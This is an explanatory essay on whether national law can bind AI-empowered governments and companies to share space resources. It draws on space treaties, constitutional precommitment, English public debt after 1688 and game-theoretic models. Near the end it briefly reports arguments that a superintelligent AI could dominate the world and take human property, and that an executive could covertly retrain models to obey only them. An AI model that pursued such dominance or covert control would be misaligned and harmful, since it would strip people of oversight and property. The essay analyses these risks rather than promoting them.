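# Can national law bind AI-empowered governments and companies to share space resources?

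## Why write rules for sharing space resources into national law?

Space resources are materials and energy that people obtain beyond Earth, such as lunar water, asteroid metals and sunlight collected in space. A sharing rule legally requires whoever obtains them to pass part of their value to others. Some writers on advanced AI want governments to settle the main rules soon, while these resources are still mostly out of reach. They fear that AI will make one government or company so much stronger than the rest that nobody will be able to make it share. A country can write a sharing rule into its own law now, without waiting for anyone else. It is much less clear whether the rule would still bind a government or company that later became that strong.

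### What AI has to do with space

Getting to space has become cheaper. In *Space governance*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours puts the cost of launching a kilogram at roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle and under $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. The larger reason for interest in space resources is MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in which AI systems first take over research. They estimate that AI's research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, against about 4% a year for human researchers. At those rates, AI would do nearly all research soon after its effort matched that of humans. They think it more likely than not that a century's worth of technological progress would then fit into a decade.

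Industry changes next, as AI-controlled robots replace human workers in mines, factories and power plants, and the factories build more factories. Human labour no longer limits output, which MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest could double every few years or even every few months. This growth continues until it meets a physical limit. They put humanity's present energy production at about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which leaves room for a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13 doublings. Heat would cause trouble before then. They estimate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the incoming sunlight would warm the planet by tens of degrees. To keep growing, the economy would have to expand beyond Earth.

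How much more is there? The International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) gives the standard values. The Sun emits 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts. At Earth's distance, 1,361 watts of sunlight fall on each square metre that faces the Sun. Earth blocks as much sunlight as a flat disc with the same radius, 6.3781 × 10⁶ metres.

- Area of the disc: π × (6.3781 × 10⁶ m)² ≈ 1.278 × 10¹⁴ m²
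- Sunlight that Earth intercepts: 1,361 W/m² × 1.278 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 1.74 × 10¹⁷ W
- Sun's output divided by Earth's share: 3.828 × 10²⁶ W ÷ 1.74 × 10¹⁷ W ≈ 2.2 × 10⁹

The Sun therefore emits roughly two billion times as much energy as Earth receives. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *The Solar Constant* gives slightly different figures for both quantities, but they yield the same ratio. (MacAskill and Moorhouse write that Earth intercepts "two-billionths" of the Sun's output, but this should be one part in two billion.) This ratio is an upper limit on what could be collected, since capturing all of the light would take equipment on every side of the Sun. But a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output would still be some 220,000 times the sunlight that falls on Earth.

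### How a temporary lead could become permanent

The philosopher William MacAskill draws the political conclusion in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Suppose a country or company gains a temporary lead in AI and robotics and uses it to take resources in the solar system that nobody owns. It attacks no one, and no rival loses anything it already had. But the new energy and materials help it grow, and by the time rivals have the same technology, its economy is far larger than theirs. In a shorter piece, *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill describes the possible end state as one country or company with more power than the rest of the world combined. From here on, "AI-empowered" describes a government or company that AI has made much stronger and less dependent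 on human workers, officials or soldiers.

A head start alone does not make this happen. If two countries both double their space industry every year and one began a year earlier, its industry stays twice as large as the other's for as long as both can grow. The lead becomes permanent when there are no resources left to take. The early starter then holds two thirds of everything (eight ninths if it began three years earlier), and the other country has no free resources with which to catch up. The gap widens sooner if growth speeds up over time, a case that MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider. In the notes to a podcast episode, Forethought adds some practical advantages of going first: scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from failed attempts, and equipment that never has to be launched from Earth.

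MacAskill and Moorhouse offer Russia as a historical parallel. Its territory grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. The modern Russian state still draws much of its power from that land, despite the upheavals in between. This is good evidence that holdings can outlast the rulers who acquired them, but weaker evidence that a takeover can be peaceful, because Russia took much of its land by force from people who lived there.

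The argument also depends on rivals not intervening. Its authors acknowledge that other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could if an exclusive grab plainly broke international law. MacAskill therefore suggests either making such grabs clearly illegal or agreeing in advance how to allocate the resources. A sharing rule is a version of the second option, since it allows the extraction and takes a share.

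Proposals for dividing the wealth of space already differ considerably. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of the coming decades, would distribute claims on cosmic resources broadly and let people sell them, according to a reply on the forum LessWrong, *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*. The reply argues for shares that nobody can sell. It cites Russia's voucher privatisation after the Soviet collapse, when ordinary people sold their shares in state companies cheaply and a few buyers ended up in control. Both designs assume that whoever holds the resources will keep honouring the claims.

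### What international law leaves open

The main international agreement is the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* of 1967, known as the Outer Space Treaty. Article I requires states to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries. Article II forbids national appropriation of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means", so no state may annex an asteroid. *Regulation of space resource rights* (Masson-Zwaan and Palkovitz, 2017) points out that the treaty has no explicit rule on whether a company may own the metal it mines there, and governments interpret this omission in opposite ways. Luxembourg's government compares space mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch although nobody owns the sea. Russia told the UN's space committee in 2016 that space mining contradicts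 the ban. *Star Wars*, an essay from the British think tank Common Wealth, argues that until recently the ban was usually understood to cover private appropriation as well, because private property needs a state to guarantee it. The Moon Agreement of 1979 commits its parties to set up an international regime for mining, but it had only 17 parties in late 2016, and none of them was a space power. The Outer Space Treaty's general duty to benefit all countries sets no percentage, creates no fund and appoints nobody to collect the money, so a state that wants those things has to legislate for them itself.

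Talks at the United Nations have not closed the gap. In *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, Freeland and Ahmed (2025) list the points on which their UN working group lacks a common understanding. These include a statement that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" and whether later work should cover rules on sharing benefits. In April 2026 the group was aiming for consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. At that session, the Czech delegation said benefit sharing must remain central to any framework, while another delegation saw no need for further binding agreements. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) complained that only a limited number of countries can extract space resources. Any text the group agrees on will be a set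 of recommendations.

National legislatures have moved faster. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own what they recover in space, and Luxembourg had its own draft within a year. National law is also backed by courts, tax offices and police, which the treaty lacks, and any party can leave the treaty on one year's notice. MacAskill thinks that decisions of the leading countries, above all the United States, could set precedents for everyone else. His example is a clause that would make claims to resources beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, which is narrower than a sharing rule. But his point about timing applies to sharing rules too. He expects little resistance to such a clause now, because the people who would have to object think rapid expansion into space is vanishingly unlikely in the next few decades. 80,000 Hours also hopes that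 early texts can last, and cites the US Constitution, which has survived while the country's population grew more than 100-fold, though this is a single case and a famous success.

### The example clause and where it could sit

A hypothetical clause in national law could require that 10% of the net value of space resources obtained by anyone under the state's jurisdiction go into a fund that pays the money out equally per person. Net value is what the resources are worth minus the cost of obtaining them. If a company brings in metals worth $100 billion at a cost of $60 billion, it owes $4 billion, and in a country of 40 million people each person receives $100. This is a resource fund, a public fund that saves or distributes income from natural resources under set rules.

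What a national law would require governments and companies to share depends on how it defines space resources. The UN working group's draft excludes solar energy in a passage that is still in brackets because the members have not agreed on it. A legislature that copied that passage would exempt sunlight, the resource behind the factor of two billion. Sunlight is also hard to value. A company that used it to run its own computers in orbit would never sell it, so the state would have to set a price.

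The clause could go in any of three places in a country's law. One is the constitution, which sets up the institutions of the state and overrides conflicting ordinary laws, at least where courts can strike those laws down. Amending a constitution usually takes more than a simple majority, for instance a two-thirds vote in parliament or a referendum. Another is a statute, an ordinary law that the legislature passes by simple majority and a later legislature can repeal the same way. A statute may also include a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

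Or the clause could create a property right. Each person might own a share in the fund, or the fund might own a tenth of whatever a licensed company extracts. The advantage is that in many countries the state cannot take a vested right, one that somebody has already acquired, without legal process and usually compensation. Companies can hold vested rights too, and may invoke them against a levy imposed after they were licensed. A country could also combine all three options, with the 10% in the constitution, the running of the fund in a statute and the individual shares as property.

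Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law. Formal entrenchment does this through the legal text, using amendment thresholds or an eternity clause, a constitutional provision that declares another provision unamendable. Legislators often use it as a form of precommitment, limiting their own later choices because they expect to be tempted to choose badly. A rule can also be entrenched in practice, when people with power defend it. In many countries a simple majority could abolish the public pension, but governments leave it alone because pensioners vote. The most robust case is a self-enforcing rule, which each powerful party prefers to keep as long as it expects the others to keep it.

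### Valid law and obeyed law

A government 30 years from now might want to spend the fund on its army. If the clause protecting the fund is in a statute, parliament can repeal it and legally take the money from then on. If the clause is in the constitution and the government lacks the votes to amend it, a court can declare the seizure void. Whether the money then stays in the fund depends on the official who signs the transfer, the police who would enforce the judgment, and the voters who might punish the government. The fund could therefore be emptied while the clause is still valid. Conversely, governments sometimes keep paying out under a statute that they could quickly repeal.

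Regime change, the replacement of those who rule or of the constitutional order, makes the difference between the two questions greater. It can come by election, coup, revolution or negotiated transition. The old constitution still applies to a newly elected government, but a revolution may bring a new constitution and new judges, and a clause that was unamendable under the old order then applies only if the new rulers choose to keep it.

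The example clause has to bind both a later government that wants the fund and a company that wants to keep its 10%. The government can change statutes and, with time, may be able to choose the judges. The company cannot make law, but it holds the resources and writes the accounts, so it can understate what it collected, fight the levy in court or try to move out of the state's reach. The clause binds the company only as far as the government is willing and able to collect. A government that is short of money or relies on the company for AI systems may prefer a private deal in which the company pays less and the public gets nothing.

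## The view that early domestic law can bind later rulers

Supporters of early law think that lawmakers who act in time can make a later ruler lose more by breaking a sharing rule than by keeping it. They accept that a government strong enough to enforce such a rule is usually strong enough to break it, but they point out that some governments have kept expensive promises for generations.

### Ulysses and the mast

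In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can safely hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. The social theorist Jon Elster used this story to explain precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In Elster's account, people bind themselves when they do something now that makes them more likely to act in a certain way later. A firm resolution does not count, because the act has to change something in the outside world, as the ropes do. Taking this step must also be easier than resisting the temptation unaided. Timing therefore matters greatly to supporters of a sharing rule. A legislature gives up almost nothing by promising away a tenth of the income from asteroids before that income exists, whereas a government that already had it would be giving up real money.

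The obvious weakness in the comparison is that a parliament can repeal its own laws, while Ulysses could not untie himself. (Elster also came to doubt that the story fits constitutions, as the next section explains.) In *Parchment and Politics*, a law review article on why powerful people obey constitutions, Levinson (2011) asks what could hold rulers to the law as the ropes held Ulysses. The usual answer is courts, but judges have no troops, which leaves open why people who do have troops would obey them. Those who believe early law can bind later rulers look for the explanation in what a ruler would lose by disobeying, and their favourite example comes from the history of government debt.

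### England after 1688

English kings of the early 1600s were unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the principal, which the lenders still had not received in 1627. Two chief justices who ruled against the Crown lost their posts. Yet by the 1730s the government could borrow long-term at 3%. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) credits this change to the political settlement that followed the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary.

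Concern for their reputation had not kept earlier kings honest, even though a king who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay. Wars threatened kings' survival, and a king who may lose his throne this year cares little about the loans he could get in ten years. Some medieval rulers also turned on their lenders once they found a better source of money. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews after Italian merchants began to operate on a larger scale.

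Under the settlement after 1688, the king could no longer raise taxes, change the terms of loans or dismiss judges on his own authority, and Parliament gained the right to audit his spending. North and Weingast give two reasons why William accepted these limits. First, Parliament's side had already dethroned Charles I and James II, so the threat to remove a king was believable, and the Declaration of Rights set out what conduct would provoke it. Second, Parliament gave William enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France, so he had less need to break the settlement and more to lose by doing so.

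Parliament itself could have cheated the lenders, but many of its members represented people with wealth to protect. The Crown also had to propose public spending, and Parliament had to approve it. From 1694 the government borrowed through the new Bank of England. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, cutting the government off from the money it was still drawing.

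Lenders seem to have noticed the difference. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3% of national income to about 40%. Over the same decade, the interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 6–8% by the end of the 1690s. Lenders normally charge more interest when a borrower's debt grows, so North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to see the government as much safer.

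The main later challenge concerns the interest rates. In a reply whose main title is also *Constitutions and Commitment*, Sussman and Yafeh find that the risk premium, the extra interest lenders demand in case a borrower defaults, stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688. They also find that interest rates moved with wars and political instability for much of the 18th century. The political scientist Stasavage finds that the government's credibility varied with which party controlled Parliament.

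These findings weaken the claim that the new constitution alone reassured lenders. They do not account for the volume of lending, although the war with France also gave the government a reason to borrow far more than before. I think the creditors' own power mattered considerably too.

If Stasavage is right, the promise's reliability depended on the creditors' influence in Parliament, and the people who receive money from a space fund would need similar influence over any decision to take that money away. North and Weingast add that the Crown would very likely have defeated Parliament if it had commanded a standing army.

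### How a written rule helps people resist together

If a bank breaks a contract, a court can rule against it, and the state enforces the judgment. *Social Yes; Contract No* (Hardin, 2014) points out that a constitution has no such outside enforcer. If a government breaks its constitution, only the people who live under that government or work for it can respond. An official who is alone in refusing an illegal order will probably lose their job, but if all officials refuse, the government cannot carry out the order.

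Weingast (1997) treats this as a coordination problem in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*. Citizens can protect their rights if they act together, but their interests differ and they find it hard to agree on when to act. A written limit helps because it lets them settle in advance what counts as a breach. James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution, hoped that a bill of rights could be "a signal for rousing & uniting the superior force of the community".

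Madison expected this to work only against officials who acted against the majority. He thought a majority would ignore rights that protected a minority from it. The example clause is well designed by this test, since a government that empties the fund takes money from everyone. The clause offers less protection if most voters would rather spend the fund on something else.

Hardin's explanation involves less resistance. He argues that people mostly acquiesce in a constitution because living with the existing rules usually serves them better than trying to change them. Setting up a constitution takes a massive act of coordination, and getting everyone to switch to new rules would take another. Officials might therefore keep paying out a space fund every year because everyone else's plans assume that they will.

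### A game with ten groups

A small game shows how the wording of a rule can matter. Suppose a government would gain 100 by seizing the fund that the example clause creates. It needs the cooperation of ten groups, such as treasury officials, bank staff and police, and it loses 20 for each group that refuses. The government can punish a few groups for refusing but not all of them, so each group refuses only if it expects at least five of the ten, itself included, to do so.

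In the first case, the clause requires equal payments to everyone, and one year the payments stop. Everyone can see the breach and knows that the others can see it too. If each group therefore expects the rest to refuse, all ten refuse, and the government loses 10 × 20 = 200 because of the seizure. A government that foresees this loss does not seize the fund.

A law might require only that space resources "benefit the nation". The government could then spend the fund on its army and call this a national benefit. Some groups consider it theft, but they do not know how many others agree. If each group expects fewer than five refusals, nobody refuses and the government takes the money unopposed. This can happen even when four groups are certain that the government has broken the law, because they know that four are too few.

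| Situation | Groups that refuse | Cost to the government | Gain minus cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear rule; groups expect the others to refuse | 10 | 200 | −100 |
| Vague rule; groups expect fewer than five refusals | 0 | 0 | +100 |
| Clear rule as above, but the fund is worth 300 | 10 | 200 | +100 |

Clear wording works only by changing what the groups expect of one another. If they all expect the others to give in, the government can break even a clear rule without penalty. Under a vague rule, they may still resist if something else brings them together, such as a public protest. The last row of the table is more worrying for a space fund, because it shows that this government can never lose more than 200 from resistance. A fund that grows large enough therefore becomes worth seizing whatever the law says. The game also assumes that the government needs people in all ten groups. A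 later section drops this assumption and replaces some of them with AI.

Under the example clause, anyone can check whether a payment arrived and whether a neighbour received the same amount, but hardly anyone can check net value, which the clause leaves vague. If the government lets the mining company from the earlier example report costs of $90 billion instead of $60 billion, the levy falls from $4 billion to $1 billion and each person's payment from $100 to $25. The public cannot easily tell whether mining has become more expensive or somebody has made a private deal. A levy of 4% on gross value would raise the same $4 billion in this example and be harder to dispute, although it would also charge companies that were losing money.

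### What else keeps a rule in place

Coordination is also the first mechanism Levinson describes. People who lose an election may accept the result because rejecting it could lead to civil war, even if they would have preferred another system. Written rules are most useful for coordination when people care more about having an answer than about which answer it is, as with the minimum age for a president. When the stakes are high, politicians find ways to interpret even clear wording to suit themselves. A fund holding a large part of a country's wealth would be a high-stakes case.

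Repeated dealings can also make restraint worthwhile. A party in government may leave the courts or the central bank alone because it expects to be in opposition one day and wants its rivals to show the same restraint then. Parties could leave a resource fund alone for the same reason, but only if they value the future enough, agree on what counts as cheating and expect to keep dealing with each other. A party that never expects to lose power has no such reason to hold back.

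Over time, people also invest in existing arrangements. Political parties organise themselves around a country's electoral system, and campaign groups hire lawyers who know how to use its courts. They defend the system because they would lose much of this investment if it changed. A space fund would acquire accountants and administrators, and perhaps banks that lend against future payments.

Levinson's next mechanism, political feedback, is probably the best argument for paying the money to individuals. Some policies create or strengthen the groups that later defend them. Pensioners defend public pensions, and in the United States homeowners and lenders defend the tax deduction on mortgage interest. Popular enthusiasm for a reform fades much faster than the interests of those who would profit from repealing it. A fund that pays everyone would give the whole electorate a continuing reason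 to care, although a small payment might not make anyone care very much.

Finally, after a few decades, an arrangement that began as a controversial choice can seem so normal that hardly anyone thinks of changing it. But a constitution can also weaken with age, because the interests that produced its rules may disappear.

Chafetz, in *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, replies that Levinson leaves out political morality. Drawing on Aristotle, Chafetz argues that people sometimes keep to a constitution because they feel obliged to accept the community's decision about the common good. Even a few groups that feel this obligation could change the outcome of the ten-group game. Four groups achieved nothing there when they refused only if they expected enough others to refuse too. Suppose instead that four groups will refuse on principle, whatever the others do.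 If the other six know this and also object to the seizure, each can count on at least five refusals including its own, so all ten refuse.

Levinson considered moral duty but doubted it was enough, because people who want to do the right thing may think something else matters more than the law. Abraham Lincoln put saving the Union ahead of constitutional limits on the presidency, and many Americans still think he was right. A government could likewise claim it needed the space fund to save the country from an enemy.

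All these forces probably protect institutions better than they protect individual policies. In Levinson's example, a divided university faculty might never agree on a single appointment but might still accept the decisions of an appointments committee. Each side loses some votes and expects to win others, and nobody wants to fight over every post. The 10% rate in the example clause is more like a single appointment. Lawmakers could protect it better by assigning it to a body that many groups need for other reasons, such as the one that runs public pensions.

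Grossman (2002), in *Constitution or Conflict?*, uses a formal model to show the limits of any such design. In the model, two parties either settle a recurring dispute under a constitution or fight over it. They can settle it peacefully only if neither has too much at stake compared with what it would lose by fighting, and neither has too big an advantage in a fight. Grossman applies the model to the secession of the Southern US states in 1861 and the Nazi takeover of Germany in 1933. A low rate helps to keep the stakes down, since a company that pays 10% of its profit keeps the other 90%. It does much less to restrain a company or government that could win a fight easily and with few losses.

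### Proposals for space

MacAskill's clause would require international agreement for claims beyond the solar system. The Forethought essay also offers a version that would let spacecraft leave the solar system only if inspectors had verified that the purpose was scientific. A breach of such a clause, which withholds permission, is easier to spot than a breach of a sharing rule, which requires payment, because a launch is harder to hide than an inflated cost. "International agreement" is a vaguer condition. Unless the law specifies which countries must agree and by what majority, a government could sign a treaty with two allies and declare the condition met.

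MacAskill also thinks that public discussion now could set defaults for later negotiations between countries and companies. The coordination account suggests that negotiators who cannot agree on anything better may fall back on a rule everyone already knows, and anyone who wants a different rule has to persuade the others. Early wording can also shape what people argue about. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, repeatedly refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although the other bodies in the solar system hold vastly more resources than the Moon.

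Early lawmakers may also write fairer rules. Levinson notes that people tend to judge an institution more impartially when they cannot predict how it will affect them, and a legislator today does not know which company will mine the first valuable asteroid or whether their own constituents will work for it. Legislators can still partly predict who will benefit, since some countries and launch companies are already well ahead. The US law of 2015 lets companies own what they recover without sharing it, and every investor who relies on that law has a reason to defend it. This is a good argument for acting soon, because a legislature that waits may find that not sharing has become the default.

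MacAskill offers these ideas tentatively and expects many of the essay's proposals to prove misguided on closer study. He also suggests that rules on space resources should expire unless legislators renew them, which would bind the future less than permanent rules would. Another suggestion is a rule that takes effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. The delay would make the rule even easier to pass, because nobody would have to pay anything for years.

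But until the first payments arrive, the example clause has no recipients to defend it, no staff with jobs to protect and no habit of compliance. If AI speeds up industry as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the fund could go from empty to enormous within a few years, leaving little time for these to develop. By comparison, the English government took about four decades after 1688 to get its borrowing costs down to 3%. To give the clause defenders in time, a legislature could start the levy with the first small sales of lunar water and pay out the proceeds every year, even if each person received only a few cents.

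## The view that law yields to those who no longer need others

Even after decades of habit, a sharing rule can fail if the ruler no longer depends on its recipients or staff. Sceptics think rulers keep expensive promises because they need lenders, soldiers, officials or voters, and stop keeping them when that need ends. They would first ask who could stop a government from emptying the fund, and then how well lawmakers had drafted the example clause.

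### Parchment barriers

In *Federalist No. 48* (1788), Madison called written limits on power "parchment barriers" and gave two examples of their failure. Virginia's constitution required the legislature, the executive and the courts to stay separate. But the legislature controlled the pay of governors and judges, and Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that it often decided cases that belonged to the courts. In Pennsylvania, an official council found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing them for the public, violated the right to trial by jury and changed judges' salaries that the constitution fixed. Madison blamed some of these breaches on the war with Britain, but most on a badly designed government.

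Madison's remedy was to give each branch the means to resist the others. This suggests that trustees of a space fund will guard it poorly if they rely on the government for their pay and reappointment, whatever the clause requires. Independent trustees would do better, but Levinson points out that Madison never explained why rules about who decides should be safer than other rules. A majority that can ignore a spending limit may also be able to change how the country appoints its trustees.

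The coordination account in the previous section relies on Madison's hope that a written charter can rally people against their rulers. Madison expressed this hope in an October 1788 letter to Jefferson, part of the *Correspondence on a Bill of Rights*. He had monarchies in mind, where the "latent force of the nation" is greater than the king's. An AI-empowered government could be stronger than the nation even if most people opposed it.

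Jefferson replied that a bill of rights gives judges a legal check, and compared it to an extra brace that often keeps a building up, though not always. He also thought that an unnecessary declaration did small, repairable harm, while a missing one did permanent harm. This is a good reason to write the clause when the two sides are fairly evenly matched, but a weaker one if the government is many times stronger than everyone who might resist it.

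### Who holds the ropes?

Elster popularised the comparison between constitutions and Ulysses at the mast but later withdrew much of it. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, Elster suggested that voters use fixed elections to protect themselves against their own impulsiveness. In *My Most Regretted Statements*, Elster (2017) admits that no electorate ever did this. The historian Jens Arup Seip had objected: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth, and adds that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears.

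A space-sharing rule fits Seip's description well. The legislators who would pass it own no asteroids, and most of the companies and governments it is meant to bind do not exist yet. Legislators therefore give up little by making the promise, as the previous section explained, but the people who would have to keep it had no part in making it.

Elster also doubted whether constitutions can bind anyone at all. Somebody who expects to get drunk can give their car keys to a friend, but a society has nobody outside itself to restrain it. Elster allows a partial exception for bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, which can make a breach more expensive but cannot prevent it. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) also quotes an older answer from the philosopher Spinoza, who compared a king's ministers to the crew who kept Ulysses tied to the mast when he ordered them to release him. Ministers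 who refuse an illegal order are obeying the laws that the king has already approved. On this account, the law binds the king only while he needs ministers to carry out his orders.

### Promises from a parliament that can do anything

*The Paradox of Omnipotence* (David Law, 2005) applies to lawmakers the old puzzle of whether God can make a stone too heavy for God to lift. A parliament that can make any law should be able to make one that it can never repeal, but then there is a law it cannot repeal. If it cannot make such a law, its power was limited from the start. British courts accept the second kind of limit. The settlement of 1688 stopped the king from breaking promises to lenders, but it left Parliament unable to bind later parliaments. As one example, David Law noted that Britain could not commit itself irrevocably to the European Union, which it left in 2020. Thomas Hobbes made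 the general point in 1651 when he wrote that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound," a line that Levinson quotes.

A constitution that only a referendum can amend reduces this problem, because the legislature cannot repeal the clause on its own. But constitutions can also protect a government's freedom to break its commitments. American courts let states impair their own contracts when doing so is "reasonable and necessary to serve an important public purpose", which a government short of money could probably argue. The US Court of Claims could order the federal government to pay a debt but could not enforce the order, since only Congress can release the money.

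Yet Congress almost always paid. In 1962 the Supreme Court counted only 15 refusals in 70 years, a better record than private debtors had. This record is the best reply to the paradox, because it shows that people can often rely on a promise the government is free to break. David Law explains that the United States wants people to keep signing contracts with it, and that courts with a reputation for fairness make its promises more believable. Federal courts can hold individual states to their promises, if necessary with troops sent by the president. But nobody can send troops against the federal government to enforce a court's ruling, and Congress can cut the courts' funding or take cases away from them.

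The debt record is less reassuring for a space fund. A government that borrows has to convince its lenders, and the appearance of a firm commitment may be enough to do that. Robert Walpole saved the Bank of England in the 18th century with a "sinking fund" that was supposed to repay the national debt. It calmed the public, although politicians tended to spend the money on other things. The people who receive payments from a space fund lend the government nothing, so they cannot charge it a higher interest rate if the payments stop.

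### The price of breaking a constitution

Bandeira (2024), in *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots*, models how much it would cost a ruler to get past the people who guard a constitution. Each year the leader announces a tax, citizens decide how much to produce, and the leader may then try to take more. A leader who tries this loses the job at the end of the year. For a space fund, the equivalent would be the government taking money it had promised to pay out.

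Suppose citizens produce 100 each year and the promised tax is 15. The leader values each year's income at 80% of the previous year's. Keeping the promise is then worth 15 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 75. Taking everything brings in 100, so a leader without a legislature takes everything and accepts dismissal. Citizens who expect this produce less, which leaves the leader with less to tax. The leader therefore has a reason to accept a legislature that can block the tax rise.

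The leader can bribe the legislators or, if they refuse, ignore the vote and repress the opponents. Members resist only out of self-interest. Each surviving opponent has a chance of becoming the next leader, and a bribe has to match the value of that chance. Holding office from next year onwards is worth 0.8 × 75 = 60. If a tax rise needs 51 votes out of 100, any 50 members can block it, and each of them would have a one-in-fifty chance of the job. Each bribe therefore costs 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2, and 51 bribes cost about 61. The leader would gain only 100 − 75 = 25 by breaking the promise, which is less than the bribes would cost.

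Suppose repression costs 3 for each opponent. It gains the leader the whole 85 that the leader did not already have, because the leader has already lost the job by attempting the tax rise, whether or not repression follows.

| Votes needed out of 100 | Cost of bribes (gain: 25) | Cost of repression (gain: 85) | What the leader does |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 20 | 15 | 243 | Bribes legislators |
| 51 | 61 | 150 | Keeps the promise |
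| 90 | 491 | 33 | Threatens opponents |

A low voting threshold fails because the leader needs to buy only a few votes. A high threshold also fails, because a few opponents are enough to block the tax rise and the leader can repress that few. A higher threshold therefore does not always protect a fund better. If withdrawals needed a unanimous vote, the fund's safety could depend on one opposing legislator, whom the government could arrest.

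The constraint also needs a large legislature with enough members who could replace the leader and would be hard to repress. Adding weak members does not help, and Bandeira finds that no constitution works in a country with too few strong members. Public voting matters too, because when votes are secret, citizens cannot punish legislators who took bribes, and the leader can buy a few spare votes so that no single refusal would change the result. A sharing rule could at least require a recorded vote before anyone takes money out of the fund.

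Bandeira mentions two constitutions that failed. Sudan's army signed a power-sharing charter with civilian leaders in 2019 and took full control in a coup in 2021. Eswatini became independent in 1968 with a parliament on the British model, and less than five years later King Sobhuza II abandoned the constitution and ruled by decree. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. Supporters of early law could also reply that neither text had lasted long enough to gain many defenders.

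AI could change the model's numbers, although the model is not about AI. If machines did most of the arresting and the cost of repression fell from 3 to 0.5 per opponent, repressing all 100 legislators would cost only 50. That is less than the leader's gain of 85, so no voting rule would protect the promise. A legislature of 400 strong members that decided by simple majority would restore the constraint, because any 200 of them could block the rise and repressing 200 would cost 100, more than the leader's gain. If repression cost nothing, no legislature would be large enough to constrain the leader. Bandeira assumes that repressing a large enough opposition is too costly and sets the opposite case aside as uninteresting, but that case is the one that worries sceptics about AI.

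Bandeira's model also assumes that citizens can remove a leader who breaks the promise. If they cannot, opponents have no chance of taking over, and the leader can buy their votes for almost nothing. Higher productivity helps the constitution in the model because it makes office more valuable and bribes therefore more expensive. Productivity gains from AI might not help in the same way. The leader accepts limits only because frightened citizens would produce less, and a government whose own robots mine the asteroids does not have to reassure citizens.

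### When people still run the government or company

Writers on AI apply this argument both to people who control powerful AI and to AI systems that nobody controls. Domestic entrenchment mainly concerns the people who control AI. A president or chief executive is still subject to the state's law, and lawmakers can influence how many other people each of them needs.

Some sceptics argue that today's property claims, such as shares in AI companies, would not survive the arrival of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. They see ownership as an entry in a government database that lasts only while someone powerful enough enforces it. Suppose a chief executive has an AI that obeys no one else and can defeat any opponent. The company's board could legally dismiss the executive but could not make them leave. Similarly, a tax office could not force the executive to hand over 10%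 of the asteroid metal.

However, a chief executive cannot easily obtain such an AI. Many people write the instructions that a company's models follow, and train and test the models on them. The executive would have to replace these people with skilled accomplices, hide the change from colleagues and the government for months, and stay so far ahead that no rival could intervene. Somebody about to become enormously rich legally might not risk prison for more. This reply is fairly strong when one person acts alone, but weaker when a whole company shares the motive, and weaker still for a government, which could order the change openly. A later section covers how far AI could replace the officials and soldiers who might refuse, and whether developers can build AI that itself refuses illegal orders.

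### When AI itself is the stronger party

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superhuman AI to wipe out humanity if anyone builds it. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of their book's online supplement, they argue that a single AI might dominate the world and need no legal order. If there were many AIs, they might respect one another's property and still take ours. Just as people do not call a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs, other AIs might not think less of an AI that robbed humans. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They cannot say when or how the human residents would take over, but they are confident that the mice would not stay in charge.

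If they are right, the example clause would fail along with the rest of property law, and better drafting would not help. The remedy would have to come from how developers build AI or whether they build it.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) are more hopeful about law. They argue that today's rules push humans and AIs towards conflict, because each side does best by disabling the other first. If AIs could own property, make contracts and sue, both sides would gain from trade and have more to lose by fighting. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi objects that this assumes AIs will want to buy human labour. Assadi's own argument is meant to hold even when human labour is worthless and people live off what they own.

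### Weak owners who kept their property

Assadi argues that owners respect one another's property because each fears being the next victim if seizure becomes normal. Alaska's total wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could defeat Alaska in a war and could even amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights. Assadi thinks they don't seize this wealth mainly because taking everything Alaskans own would destroy trust in property everywhere. Similarly, Amazon doesn't seize the stock of a beach ice cream seller, though it is far better organised.

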